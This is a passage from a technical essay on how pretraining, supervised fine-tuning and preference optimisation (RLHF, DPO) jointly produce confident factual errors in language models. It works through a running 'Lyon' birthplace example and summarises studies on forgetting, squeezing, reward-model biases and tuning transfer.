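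Without fine-tuning, accuracy was 20.1%. Training on obscure facts raised it by 17 points, so this training was harmful only in comparison with training on well-known facts, which produced accuracy 7 points higher still.

### Interference with stored facts

Pretraining had covered every fact in Ghosal and colleagues' artificial world. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) instead varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the base model did not know. The model learned these examples more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, its tendency to give wrong answers rose linearly.

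In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this experiment to find the cause. They put each question to Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open base model, 20 times, with different example questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. The main SFT dataset had 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country a place is in or the original language of a book. They kept other known facts out of training to see whether the model would forget them.

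During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall like this when the training data contained only known facts. The table gives the final accuracies, including those for two remedies.

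| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Same data, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Same data, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 11 to 12 points lower than when trained only on known facts. The drop was larger for less firmly stored facts. Among facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had got right only some of the time, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

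Training only on well-known facts best protected the facts the model had stored well, but it harmed recall of weakly stored ones. For these, the correct answer was never the model's top answer in the initial 20 trials. Accuracy on them started at about 15–17%, then fell to 4–5% after training on known facts only, compared with about 14% after training on the mixture.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two reasons why learning one fact might damage another: the model runs out of room, or it learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. They trained the model to assign countries to invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by at most 4 points when the model learned a million identifiers, but by 39 points when it learned a million name-like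 places. If either explanation were right, the damage should have been similar in both cases.

They also made names that were partly random. With 10,000 new places, forgetting was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the partly random names, and 10.3 points for fully name-like ones. Forgetting was greater when the base model's internal representations of the new names, before any fine-tuning, more closely resembled those of real cities.

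Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a memory in which similar subjects share space. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two representations. In a simplified version, the chance of forgetting an old fact falls as this ratio rises:

m / (η √(S/d)).

m is the margin by which the old answer leads its closest rival, η is the learning rate, d is the dimension of the representations and S is the sum of the old fact's squared overlaps with the new facts. If 10,000 new facts have an average squared overlap of 0.04 with an old one, S is 400; if the average is 0.01, S is 100. The old fact needs twice the margin in the first case to be equally safe. The formula predicts which facts are more at risk, not how many the model will forget. Both the old fact's margin and the representations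 that determine the overlap at the start of SFT come from pretraining.

Self-distillation reduces forgetting while still letting the model learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture, penalising output probabilities that moved away from the copy's. Preference optimisation uses a similar penalty to keep a model near its reference model. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2. A penalty on changes to the weights reduced forgetting much less, leaving accuracy on held-out facts at 80.9%.

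In the experiment with invented places, the penalty still worked when applied only to the 76 tokens to which the copy assigned the highest probability at each position, but it gave no protection when applied to 76 random tokens. This suggests that the method works by preserving the relative probabilities of the right answer and its closest alternatives.

The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation. Accuracy after standard SFT was only 2.6 points below the base model's, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

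### Answering without knowledge

Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. The Lyon error would qualify if the base model had stored the fact that the person was born in Nantes. If it had not, SFT had no stored fact to damage, and the question is why the model answered at all.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, varied how much of the SFT data the base model knew and measured how often the tuned model declined to answer. They split the example answers into single claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each claim, sampling two answers per question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and at most two produced an answer contradicting it. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge met this standard.

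They then built three SFT datasets in which all, half or none of these claims were known. Each dataset had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained only on known claims refused 214 times. The model trained on an even mix of known and unknown claims refused 13 times, and the one trained only on unknown claims refused 4 times. In the biographies the models did write, 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of claims were correct, respectively.

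All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, so a lack of refusals cannot explain the difference. The unknown claims seem to have taught the models to answer anyway, although the answers in the three datasets also differed somewhat in length. The model trained only on known claims was more cautious but produced fewer correct claims in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the model trained on half known claims. The experiment covers a single base model and dataset.

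*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model learns new facts through standard training, its ability to detect whether it has stored an answer lags behind what it has learned, and that training can severely damage this ability. The model could then be unable to distinguish which of its answers rest on stored facts, even where SFT has not taught it to guess.

These experiments measured correctness and refusals, but not the probability that models assigned to wrong answers. They therefore help to explain why a model outputs "Lyon", but not why it assigns "Lyon" a probability of 0.98.

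### The same SFT data with another base model

In the eight-version example, the actual SFT raised the probability of "Lyon" from 0.269 to 0.731 when combined with the actual pretraining and the alternative preferences. If the SFT examples were plain, correct answers about obscure people whom the base model barely knew, they would have taught it to name a likely city.

Suppose the developers had pretrained on a corpus with several more pages about each of these people and about the person born in Nantes. The same SFT examples would teach the model to use the name in the question. They might lower the probability of "Lyon" from 0.20 to 0.05 and raise that of "Nantes".

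SFT raises the probability of "Lyon" by 0.462 with one pretraining corpus and lowers it by 0.15 with the other. The stages' effects in the original example added up in log-odds, but no change of scale can make these two effects equal, because one is an increase and the other a decrease. Their average, an increase of 0.156, describes neither model. The effect of the SFT data can therefore be stated only for a particular base model.

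If a base model spreads its probability over several cities, the SFT data can determine whether it declines, guesses or gives the right answer. If the base model is already confident in "Lyon", SFT is less able to change its answer. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that a base model's high-confidence errors tend to persist even when the SFT data contains the right answer. The paper's remedy is to continue pretraining the base model on text about the disputed facts.

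When Kaplan and colleagues removed the unknown facts from the SFT data, the forgetting disappeared, which is good evidence that those examples caused it. One might argue from this that SFT is clearly to blame for an error if changing SFT alone removes it. The result also gives developers a practical reason to change the SFT data, since changing a few thousand examples is far cheaper than repeating pretraining.

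But whether a fact is "unknown" depends on the base model as well as the example. Had pretraining stored those 8,000 facts firmly, the same SFT dataset would have contained only known facts, and there would have been little reason to expect forgetting. A change to pretraining alone could therefore have prevented it too. Self-distillation prevented most of it without changing the corpus or the SFT examples. Developers can reduce the forgetting by changing SFT, but each stage's share of the responsibility still depends on the rule used to divide it.

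## Preference optimisation builds on the answers a model already favours

Unlike SFT, preference optimisation has a formula that seems to separate its effect from that of earlier training. The exact solution to its objective has separate terms for the starting model and the reward, and these add on the log-odds scale.

### The exact solution

Reinforcement learning with a reward model maximises the average reward of the model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write p(y) for the model's probability of an answer y, p_ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the model's answers, multiplied by a number β that the developer chooses. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

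Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p_ref(y)),

where the probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the sum, and at the maximum the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero:

r(y) − β (log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log p(y) equals log p_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Therefore

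p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward reweights the reference model's answers but cannot introduce new ones, because an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

log(p(a)/p(b)) = log(p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the solution, so only the differences in reward between those answers matter.

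In the Lyon case, suppose that "I don't know" is the only other answer and that the SFT checkpoint gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.731, or log-odds of 1. If β is 0.1 and the reward for "Lyon" is higher by 0.3, preference optimisation adds 0.3/0.1 = 3 to the log-odds. This brings them to 4, a probability of 0.982, as in the eight-version example. Raising the probability from there to 1 would increase the average reward by 0.0054 but the penalty by 0.0072, so the optimum is 0.982.

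A reward difference of 0.3 is small. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one to the other, so a difference of 0.3 means that 57% of labellers prefer "Lyon". *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the solution as the reference ratio times the 1/β power of the odds of preference. At β = 0.1, a 57% majority multiplies the odds of "Lyon" by 20, and a 70% majority multiplies them by about 4,800. The final model can therefore give a probability near 1 to an answer on which the labellers were divided. At β = 0.2, the 57% majority would give "Lyon" a probability of 0.924, which is too low for a confident error.

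### Where the split stops being clean

The eight-version example assumed that the stages add up in log-odds, whereas here the addition follows from the objective. But the formula only separates preference optimisation from everything before it, because the reference log-odds combines the effects of pretraining and SFT. A reference log-odds of 1 could come from a base model at −1 that SFT raised by 2, or from a base model at 3 that SFT lowered by 2.

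The final probability also depends on that number. With the better pretraining corpus imagined earlier, SFT left "Lyon" with a probability of 0.05, and the same reward would raise it only to 0.514. For this reward to raise "Lyon" past 0.95, the SFT checkpoint must already give it at least 0.486.

With more than two answers, the log-odds increase of 3 also depends on the reference model. Suppose the SFT checkpoint still gives "Lyon" 0.731 but splits the rest equally between "Paris" and "I don't know", and the reward is equal for both cities. The same reward now raises "Paris" as well, so "Lyon" reaches only 0.838, and its log-odds against all other answers rise by 0.64 instead of 3. The formula still holds for each pair of answers, but the overall change in "Lyon" depends on how the earlier stages divided the remaining probability.

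At the exact optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had before preference optimisation. A reward for answering plainly could therefore eliminate "I don't know" without widening Lyon's lead over Paris. In the history sketched earlier, that lead grew from 5:1 to 98:1. For preference optimisation to produce that increase at the optimum, the reward for "Lyon" would have to exceed the reward for "Paris" by about 3β. Otherwise the increase must come from SFT or from training that departs from the exact optimum.

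The formula also treats the reward as fixed, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model's scores depend partly on its base model.

### The DPO loss and its implicit reward

DPO uses the same solution in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, but it cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and obtained a loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

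loss = −log σ( β log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − β log(p(l)/p_ref(l)) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The quantity β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) is the implicit reward. When "Lyon" goes from log-odds of 1 to 4 against "I don't know", its implicit reward is higher by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, the same difference that produced the change under reinforcement learning.

Each DPO update pushes log p(w) up and log p(l) down. The push is proportional to a weight, σ(implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w), which shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. When β is small, the weight shrinks slowly. At β = 0.1, it starts at 0.5, is still 0.43 after the log-odds has moved by 3, and reaches 0.1 only after a move of 22.

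Many datasets record only one labeller's judgement for each pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the ratio between the answers' probabilities grows, however large the ratio gets. Chen and colleagues point out that an infinite ratio would be the right solution if all labellers agreed, but that one judgement is not evidence that they do.

In practice, tuned models are far from the exact solution. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For four open models with about 7 billion parameters, the figure was 53–54% after adjusting for answer length. For the exact solution, the median figure over a range of β would have been between 73% and 98%.

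This is partly because the loss can fall a lot without changing which answer is most likely. Suppose the preferred answer in a comparison is "Nantes" and the rejected one is "Lyon", but the SFT checkpoint makes "Lyon" 55 times as likely. Training that reduces this ratio to 7.4 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.598 at β = 0.1, yet "Lyon" remains more likely. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking. If SFT makes a wrong city much more likely than the right one, a correct comparison may not be enough to reverse their order.

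Training can also miss the exact solution by concentrating on too few answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for any valid answer and 0 for the rest. The exact solution would keep the reference model's variety among valid answers, but a real network may be unable to represent it. Suppose the choice is between a varied model that is valid 90% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.5, and one that repeats a single answer and is valid 99% of the time, with a KL divergence of 3. The repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below 0.036. This is a theoretical prediction of how one answer could gain on others with the same reward.

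### The squeezing effect

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain that the lost probability moves to the answer that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

This effect comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" 0.60, "Paris" 0.30 and "I don't know" 0.10, and training takes one gradient step of unit size on the logits to make "I don't know" less likely. The step adds each answer's current probability to its logit and subtracts 1 from the logit of the rejected answer, so the logits change by +0.60 for "Lyon", +0.30 for "Paris"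 and −0.90 for "I don't know".

| Answer | Before | After the gradient step | If the cities kept their ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| I don't know | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

"Lyon" gains 0.11, of which 0.07 comes from "I don't know" and 0.04 from "Paris". Lyon's lead over Paris grows from 2:1 to 2.7:1, even though nothing in this step compared the two cities. The last column shows the exact solution for a reward that treats the cities alike and reduces "I don't know" by the same amount.

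Squeezing is more severe when the rejected answer was already unlikely. If "Lyon" starts at 0.60, "Paris" at 0.399 and the rejected answer, "I don't know", at 0.001, the same step raises "Lyon" by 0.048. Almost all of that comes from "Paris", since "I don't know" had only 0.001 to lose. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely answer other than the rejected one always gains probability. The others gain equally if the initial distribution is flat, but every answer except the top one loses probability if it is sharply peaked.

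*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced squeezing in a small classifier, so squeezing doesn't require a large network. As a remedy, it proposes weakening the gradient on rejected answers that are already very unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers in reinforcement learning.

A DPO pair also pushes the preferred answer up, which can cancel the squeezing. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes change only those tokens' logits. Preferring "Lyon" to "I don't know" would then leave the logit of "Paris" unchanged. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ, as they do in longer answers after the first word that differs. For the Lyon error, squeezing would therefore have to come from comparisons of longer answers or from training on similar prompts.

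Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. During DPO on a fixed set of pairs, all of these probabilities eventually fell, even those of the preferred answers.

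The missing probability had gone to the model's top choices. In one run, the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For a 100-token answer, this would raise the typical top token's probability from 0.32 to 0.53. The experiment did not test whether the top tokens were correct, and squeezing should strengthen a correct top choice as much as a wrong one.

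DPO pushed the tracked answers down faster after ten passes of SFT than after one. Longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected answers less likely, and both make squeezing worse. The effect of the same preference data therefore depends on how long SFT lasted.

To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones during SFT, then ran the usual DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared its answers to about 1,000 test questions with those of a model given standard training. Before DPO, the modified model won 47% of comparisons according to both judges. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude. The change made the SFT checkpoint slightly worse but the final model better, so its effect on the final model could not be judged from the SFT checkpoint alone.

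Pushing answers down is not always harmful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that doing so in DPO also helped move models towards the intended behaviour on data unlike the training set, mainly late in training. It found no such stable benefit in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Answers the model never samples

Reinforcement learning from a reward model is usually on-policy, meaning the language model trains only on answers it generates itself. An answer the language model never samples gets no score, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other answers.

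The exact solution does not account for this limit. Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.731 and "Nantes" 0.001, and the reward for "Nantes" is 8β higher. According to the formula, "Nantes" should end up about four times as likely as "Lyon". But if training samples eight answers to this prompt, there is a 99.2% chance that none of them is "Nantes". The reward model would have scored the right answer highly, but it probably never gets that answer to score.

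Penalising the wrong answer may not help much either. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when training lowers the probability of an error, the logit of each alternative rises in proportion to its current probability. If "Lyon" has a probability of 0.60, "Paris" 0.30 and "Nantes" 0.10, penalising "Lyon" raises the logit of "Paris", which is also wrong, three times as much as that of "Nantes".

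A fixed set of comparisons can include "Nantes" even if the model would never produce it. But many rejected answers in such a set are also ones the model would rarely produce, and squeezing is strongest when training pushes down answers like these. On-policy training is less prone to squeezing because it pushes down answers the model was likely enough to sample. In both cases, the effect of preference optimisation depends on which answers the earlier stages made likely.

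### Moving the tuning to another base model

A tuned model's log-probability for an answer always equals the base model's log-probability plus a tuning term, which is the difference between the two. Christian and colleagues note that nearly any two models can be related this way, and they use the method to compare models from different developers, neither of which was built from the other. The fact that the sum holds therefore doesn't show that the tuning term is independent of the base. A better test is to measure the term on one base model and add it to another.

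Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) tried this in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, computes

log p(y) = log p_large base(y) + [log p_small tuned(y) − log p_small base(y)] + constant.

The term in brackets covers everything after pretraining, so for a model such as Llama-2-chat it includes both SFT and preference optimisation. The method normalises the probabilities at each token because normalising over whole answers would take too much computation.

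Mitchell and colleagues combined base models with tuning terms from models of other sizes, using the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, and had GPT-4 grade the answers to 512 prompts. Adding a small model's tuning term to a large base model produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from replacing the small tuned model with the large one. Adding a large model's tuning term to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. These results support the common view that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and much of its manner of answering comes from tuning.

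If the tuning term were fully independent of the base, and the large and small models had learned the same thing from tuning, the combination would have matched the large tuned model. The remaining 30% can't all be attributed to interaction, because some of it may come from normalising token by token, and some from a larger model learning more from the same examples. Very unlikely tokens are another source of error. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a tuning term of 4.6, larger than the 3 for "Lyon", although users would almost never see it. When Mitchell and colleagues limited the adjustment for unlikely tokens, factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at best, and stricter limits made them more frequent.

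Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (*Portable Reward Tuning*, 2025) trained the tuning term directly. They kept a base model fixed and trained a second network, the reward, so that the two together fitted a set of instruction examples. They then added the reward to a different base model with the same vocabulary. On school mathematics problems and instruction-following tests, this worked about as well as emulated fine-tuning and required running one extra model instead of two.

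They also proved that the transfer is safe under certain conditions. If the KL divergence between two base models is at most ε and no answer's reward is too extreme, the divergence between the tuned models is at most on the order of √ε. The guarantee is useful only when the base models already give similar probabilities, so it is of little use for two models that disagree over a birthplace.

In one transfer, Chijiwa and colleagues trained a reward on the 1-billion-parameter Falcon3 model and added it to the 7- and 10-billion-parameter versions, which then scored lower on a coding test than they had without any tuning. The small model had barely improved at coding during its own tuning, so they think the reward contained nothing useful about code and acted as noise. The same test went well for Llama and Qwen models. Training the reward raises the score of the right answer relative to what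 the original base model would have produced, so the reward partly corrects that model's mistakes, and a base model with different mistakes needs a different correction.

The squeezing example shows how a transfer can go wrong for a single answer. Here, the small base model favours "Lyon", the large one favours "Paris", and both receive the same push against "I don't know". The table compares the large model after its own gradient step with the large model using the small model's tuning term instead.

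| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Large base | Large base plus small model's term | Large base after its own step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| I don't know | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The borrowed term raises "Lyon" by 0.09, whereas the large model's own training would have lowered it by 0.04. Both nearly eliminate "I don't know", so a test of whether the model answers plainly would show a successful transfer. The tuning still discourages abstaining after the transfer, but which city it strengthens depends on which one the base model already favoured.

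## The pretrained model shapes what the reward model rewards

The formula for preference optimisation adds a reward to the reference model's log-odds, but in most pipelines the reward model and the reference model both start from the same pretrained model. A change to the pretraining corpus can therefore change both terms.

### Three routes from pretraining to the reward

Pretraining can affect the reward through the reward model's starting weights, the answers labellers compare, and the unfamiliar answers the reward model later scores.

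Most developers, like Ouyang and colleagues, build the reward model from a trained language model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The reward model therefore has representations of cities, hedged phrases and obscure people before it trains on any comparisons, and these come largely from pretraining. DPO's implicit reward also starts from the SFT checkpoint.

The answers that people compare come from a trained model too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which developers sample pairs of answers from the SFT checkpoint and ask people which is better. Suppose that checkpoint gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.731, "I don't know" 0.268 and "Nantes" 0.001. Of 1,000 pairs sampled for this prompt, about 392 would set "Lyon" against "I don't know". Only about two would contain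 "Nantes", so even labellers who know it is the right answer would hardly ever get to choose it. Developers who use a public set of comparisons avoid this problem, but those answers still reflect the pretraining of the models that wrote them.

Preference optimisation then changes how often the model gives each answer, and the reward model has to score answers unlike any in the comparisons it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training answers and on the tuned model's answers. Which unfamiliar answers come up depends on the policy (the model being trained), and therefore on which answers the earlier stages made likely.

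### "Love", "Freedom" and the starting model

Christian and colleagues studied how much a reward model's scores depend on the language model it started from. They tested ten leading open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma. Their method, exhaustive token search, scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question, so it finds the best- and worst-scoring answers without sampling. An earlier search of this kind compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured variations of "Freedom".

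To test whether this was a general pattern, they wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to code text. One dictionary covers agency (individual achievement, with words like "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships with others, with words like "love" and "family"). For the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. These effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. Rankings also differed for words from the other dictionary, which covers five moral themes such as fairness and loyalty, though less consistently.

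The pattern existed before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to 82 agency and communion nouns and found the same split in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. For each token, they took the difference between the two models' log-probabilities and weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, so that tokens neither model would use count for little. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 in Gemma to 0.50 in Llama scores 0.255 × 3.9, or about 1. With the smallest Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma with a Llama model, and the gap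 tended to grow with model size.

The ten reward models differed in their training data as well as their starting models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed for about the first third, but it never closed. They then varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, using another dataset. More data narrowed the gap further, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it.

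That figure may not apply to other models. A reward model built from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from the other two after about 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also showed a large gap. However, that team deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too.

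The study measured words about values, so applying its findings to confident factual errors is an inference. Labellers can often look up a birthplace, whereas a question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so with factual questions enough checked comparisons might override the starting model's influence. There is some evidence from subjects other than values. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models and tested how often they scored a correct answer above three wrong ones. In mathematics, reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built from 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and the choice of preference data had no clear effect.

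### Where the comparisons run out

Comparisons that all cover the same kind of question do not determine how a reward model scores other kinds, however many comparisons there are. Suppose a reward model scores a plain answer 0.3 above "I don't know", but subtracts an amount b from the plain answer's score if the question is about someone obscure. If every comparison concerns well-known people, any value of b fits them equally well, because the reward model always predicts that 57% of labellers will prefer the plain answer. For an obscure person, however, the plain answer "Lyon" would score 0.3 above "I don't know" if b were 0, and 0.1 below it if b were 0.4. In a real network, the equivalent of b would depend partly on how the starting model represents obscure people.

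Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much pretraining matters in such cases. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy. On answers like those in the comparisons, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, they averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

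Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed much more when choosing among new answers. Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two such models picked different winners more than half the time. Reward models from the same run scored each other's winners higher than reward models from other runs did. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the penalty for moving was weak.

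This is the closest available test of rebuilding a reward model after a change in pretraining. The models were small by current standards, and the only change was a new seed. If a new seed can change which answer the reward model scores highest, a change in what the corpus contains about a person plausibly could too, but the experiment did not measure confident errors.

Ackermann and colleagues show that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, fitting it to even unlimited comparisons from the SFT checkpoint generally does not give the best fit to the policy's later answers. They therefore retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that have become more likely. A comparison between two answers that are each three times as likely as before counts nine times as much. This improved the final model in summarisation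 and chatbot tests without new labels. But if the existing comparisons include no answers about obscure people, reweighting cannot show how labellers would have judged such answers.

### Rewards for sounding sure

In the Lyon case, a general tendency to reward assured answers would be enough to discourage "I don't know". Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found such a tendency in five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and stated others plainly. Overall, the models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when a good reward model should do the reverse. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

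The one exception was on PlausibleQA, the set of factual questions closest to the Lyon case, where a Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. The other four reward models did so between 6% and 31% of the time, so the penalty for hedging is common but not inevitable.

An earlier experiment found a similar bias towards stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added random confidence scores to answers, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and 7 to 10 for high. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. A model trained with DPO had the same bias in its implicit reward. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference optimisation than before.

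Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by training the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary training, using this reward model lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's expected calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

Neither experiment measured the probability of a token such as "Lyon". But if a reward for assured wording makes "I don't know" less likely, the lost probability has to go to other responses, including "Lyon". Such a reward could explain why the model gives an answer, but not why it chooses "Lyon".

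How a reward model scores confidence may depend on the model it started from. Two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested have 8 billion parameters and share a developer and a training pipeline, but one started from Llama and the other from Qwen. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and checked whether each reward model favoured higher labels on questions where it could pick the right answer. The correlation was 0.350 for the Llama version and 0.182 for the Qwen version.

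Fein and colleagues then removed the directions in the models' internal activations that corresponded to the confidence labels. This raised the correlation to 0.386 for Qwen but lowered it to 0.129 for Llama, so even the effect of a correction depended on the starting model. The comparison covers only two models, which may differ in later training as well as pretraining.

### Direct and total effects

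Suppose the developers of the Lyon model remove the misleading text from the corpus, pretrain again and fine-tune on the same SFT examples. In the eight-version example, the new SFT checkpoint has log-odds of −2 for "Lyon" instead of 1. If they reuse the saved reward model, it adds 3 to the log-odds as before, and "Lyon" ends with a probability of 0.731.

If they instead use the same comparisons to rebuild the reward model from the new SFT checkpoint, its scores for obscure people may change. Suppose its b is 0.4 instead of 0. A reward difference of −0.1 with β at 0.1 adds −1 to the log-odds, so "Lyon" ends at −3, a probability of 0.047. The −1 is invented. The table also includes the case in which only the reward model changes.

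| Pretraining behind the SFT checkpoint | Pretraining behind the reward model | Log-odds of "Lyon" | Probability of "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Actual | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.982 |
| Alternative | Actual | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.731 |
| Actual | Alternative | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.500 |
| Alternative | Alternative | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0.047 |

The direct effect of pretraining is the difference it makes while the reward stays fixed, here 0.982 − 0.731 = 0.251. The total effect, 0.982 − 0.047 = 0.935, also includes the difference pretraining makes by changing the reward. The direct effect matters to a developer who plans to keep the existing reward model, and the total effect to one who plans to rebuild it.

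The gap between them, 0.684, is one measure of pretraining's indirect effect through the reward model. But changing the reward model alone lowers the probability by only 0.482, so the size of the indirect effect depends on which change comes first. On the log-odds scale, the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 4 in either order.

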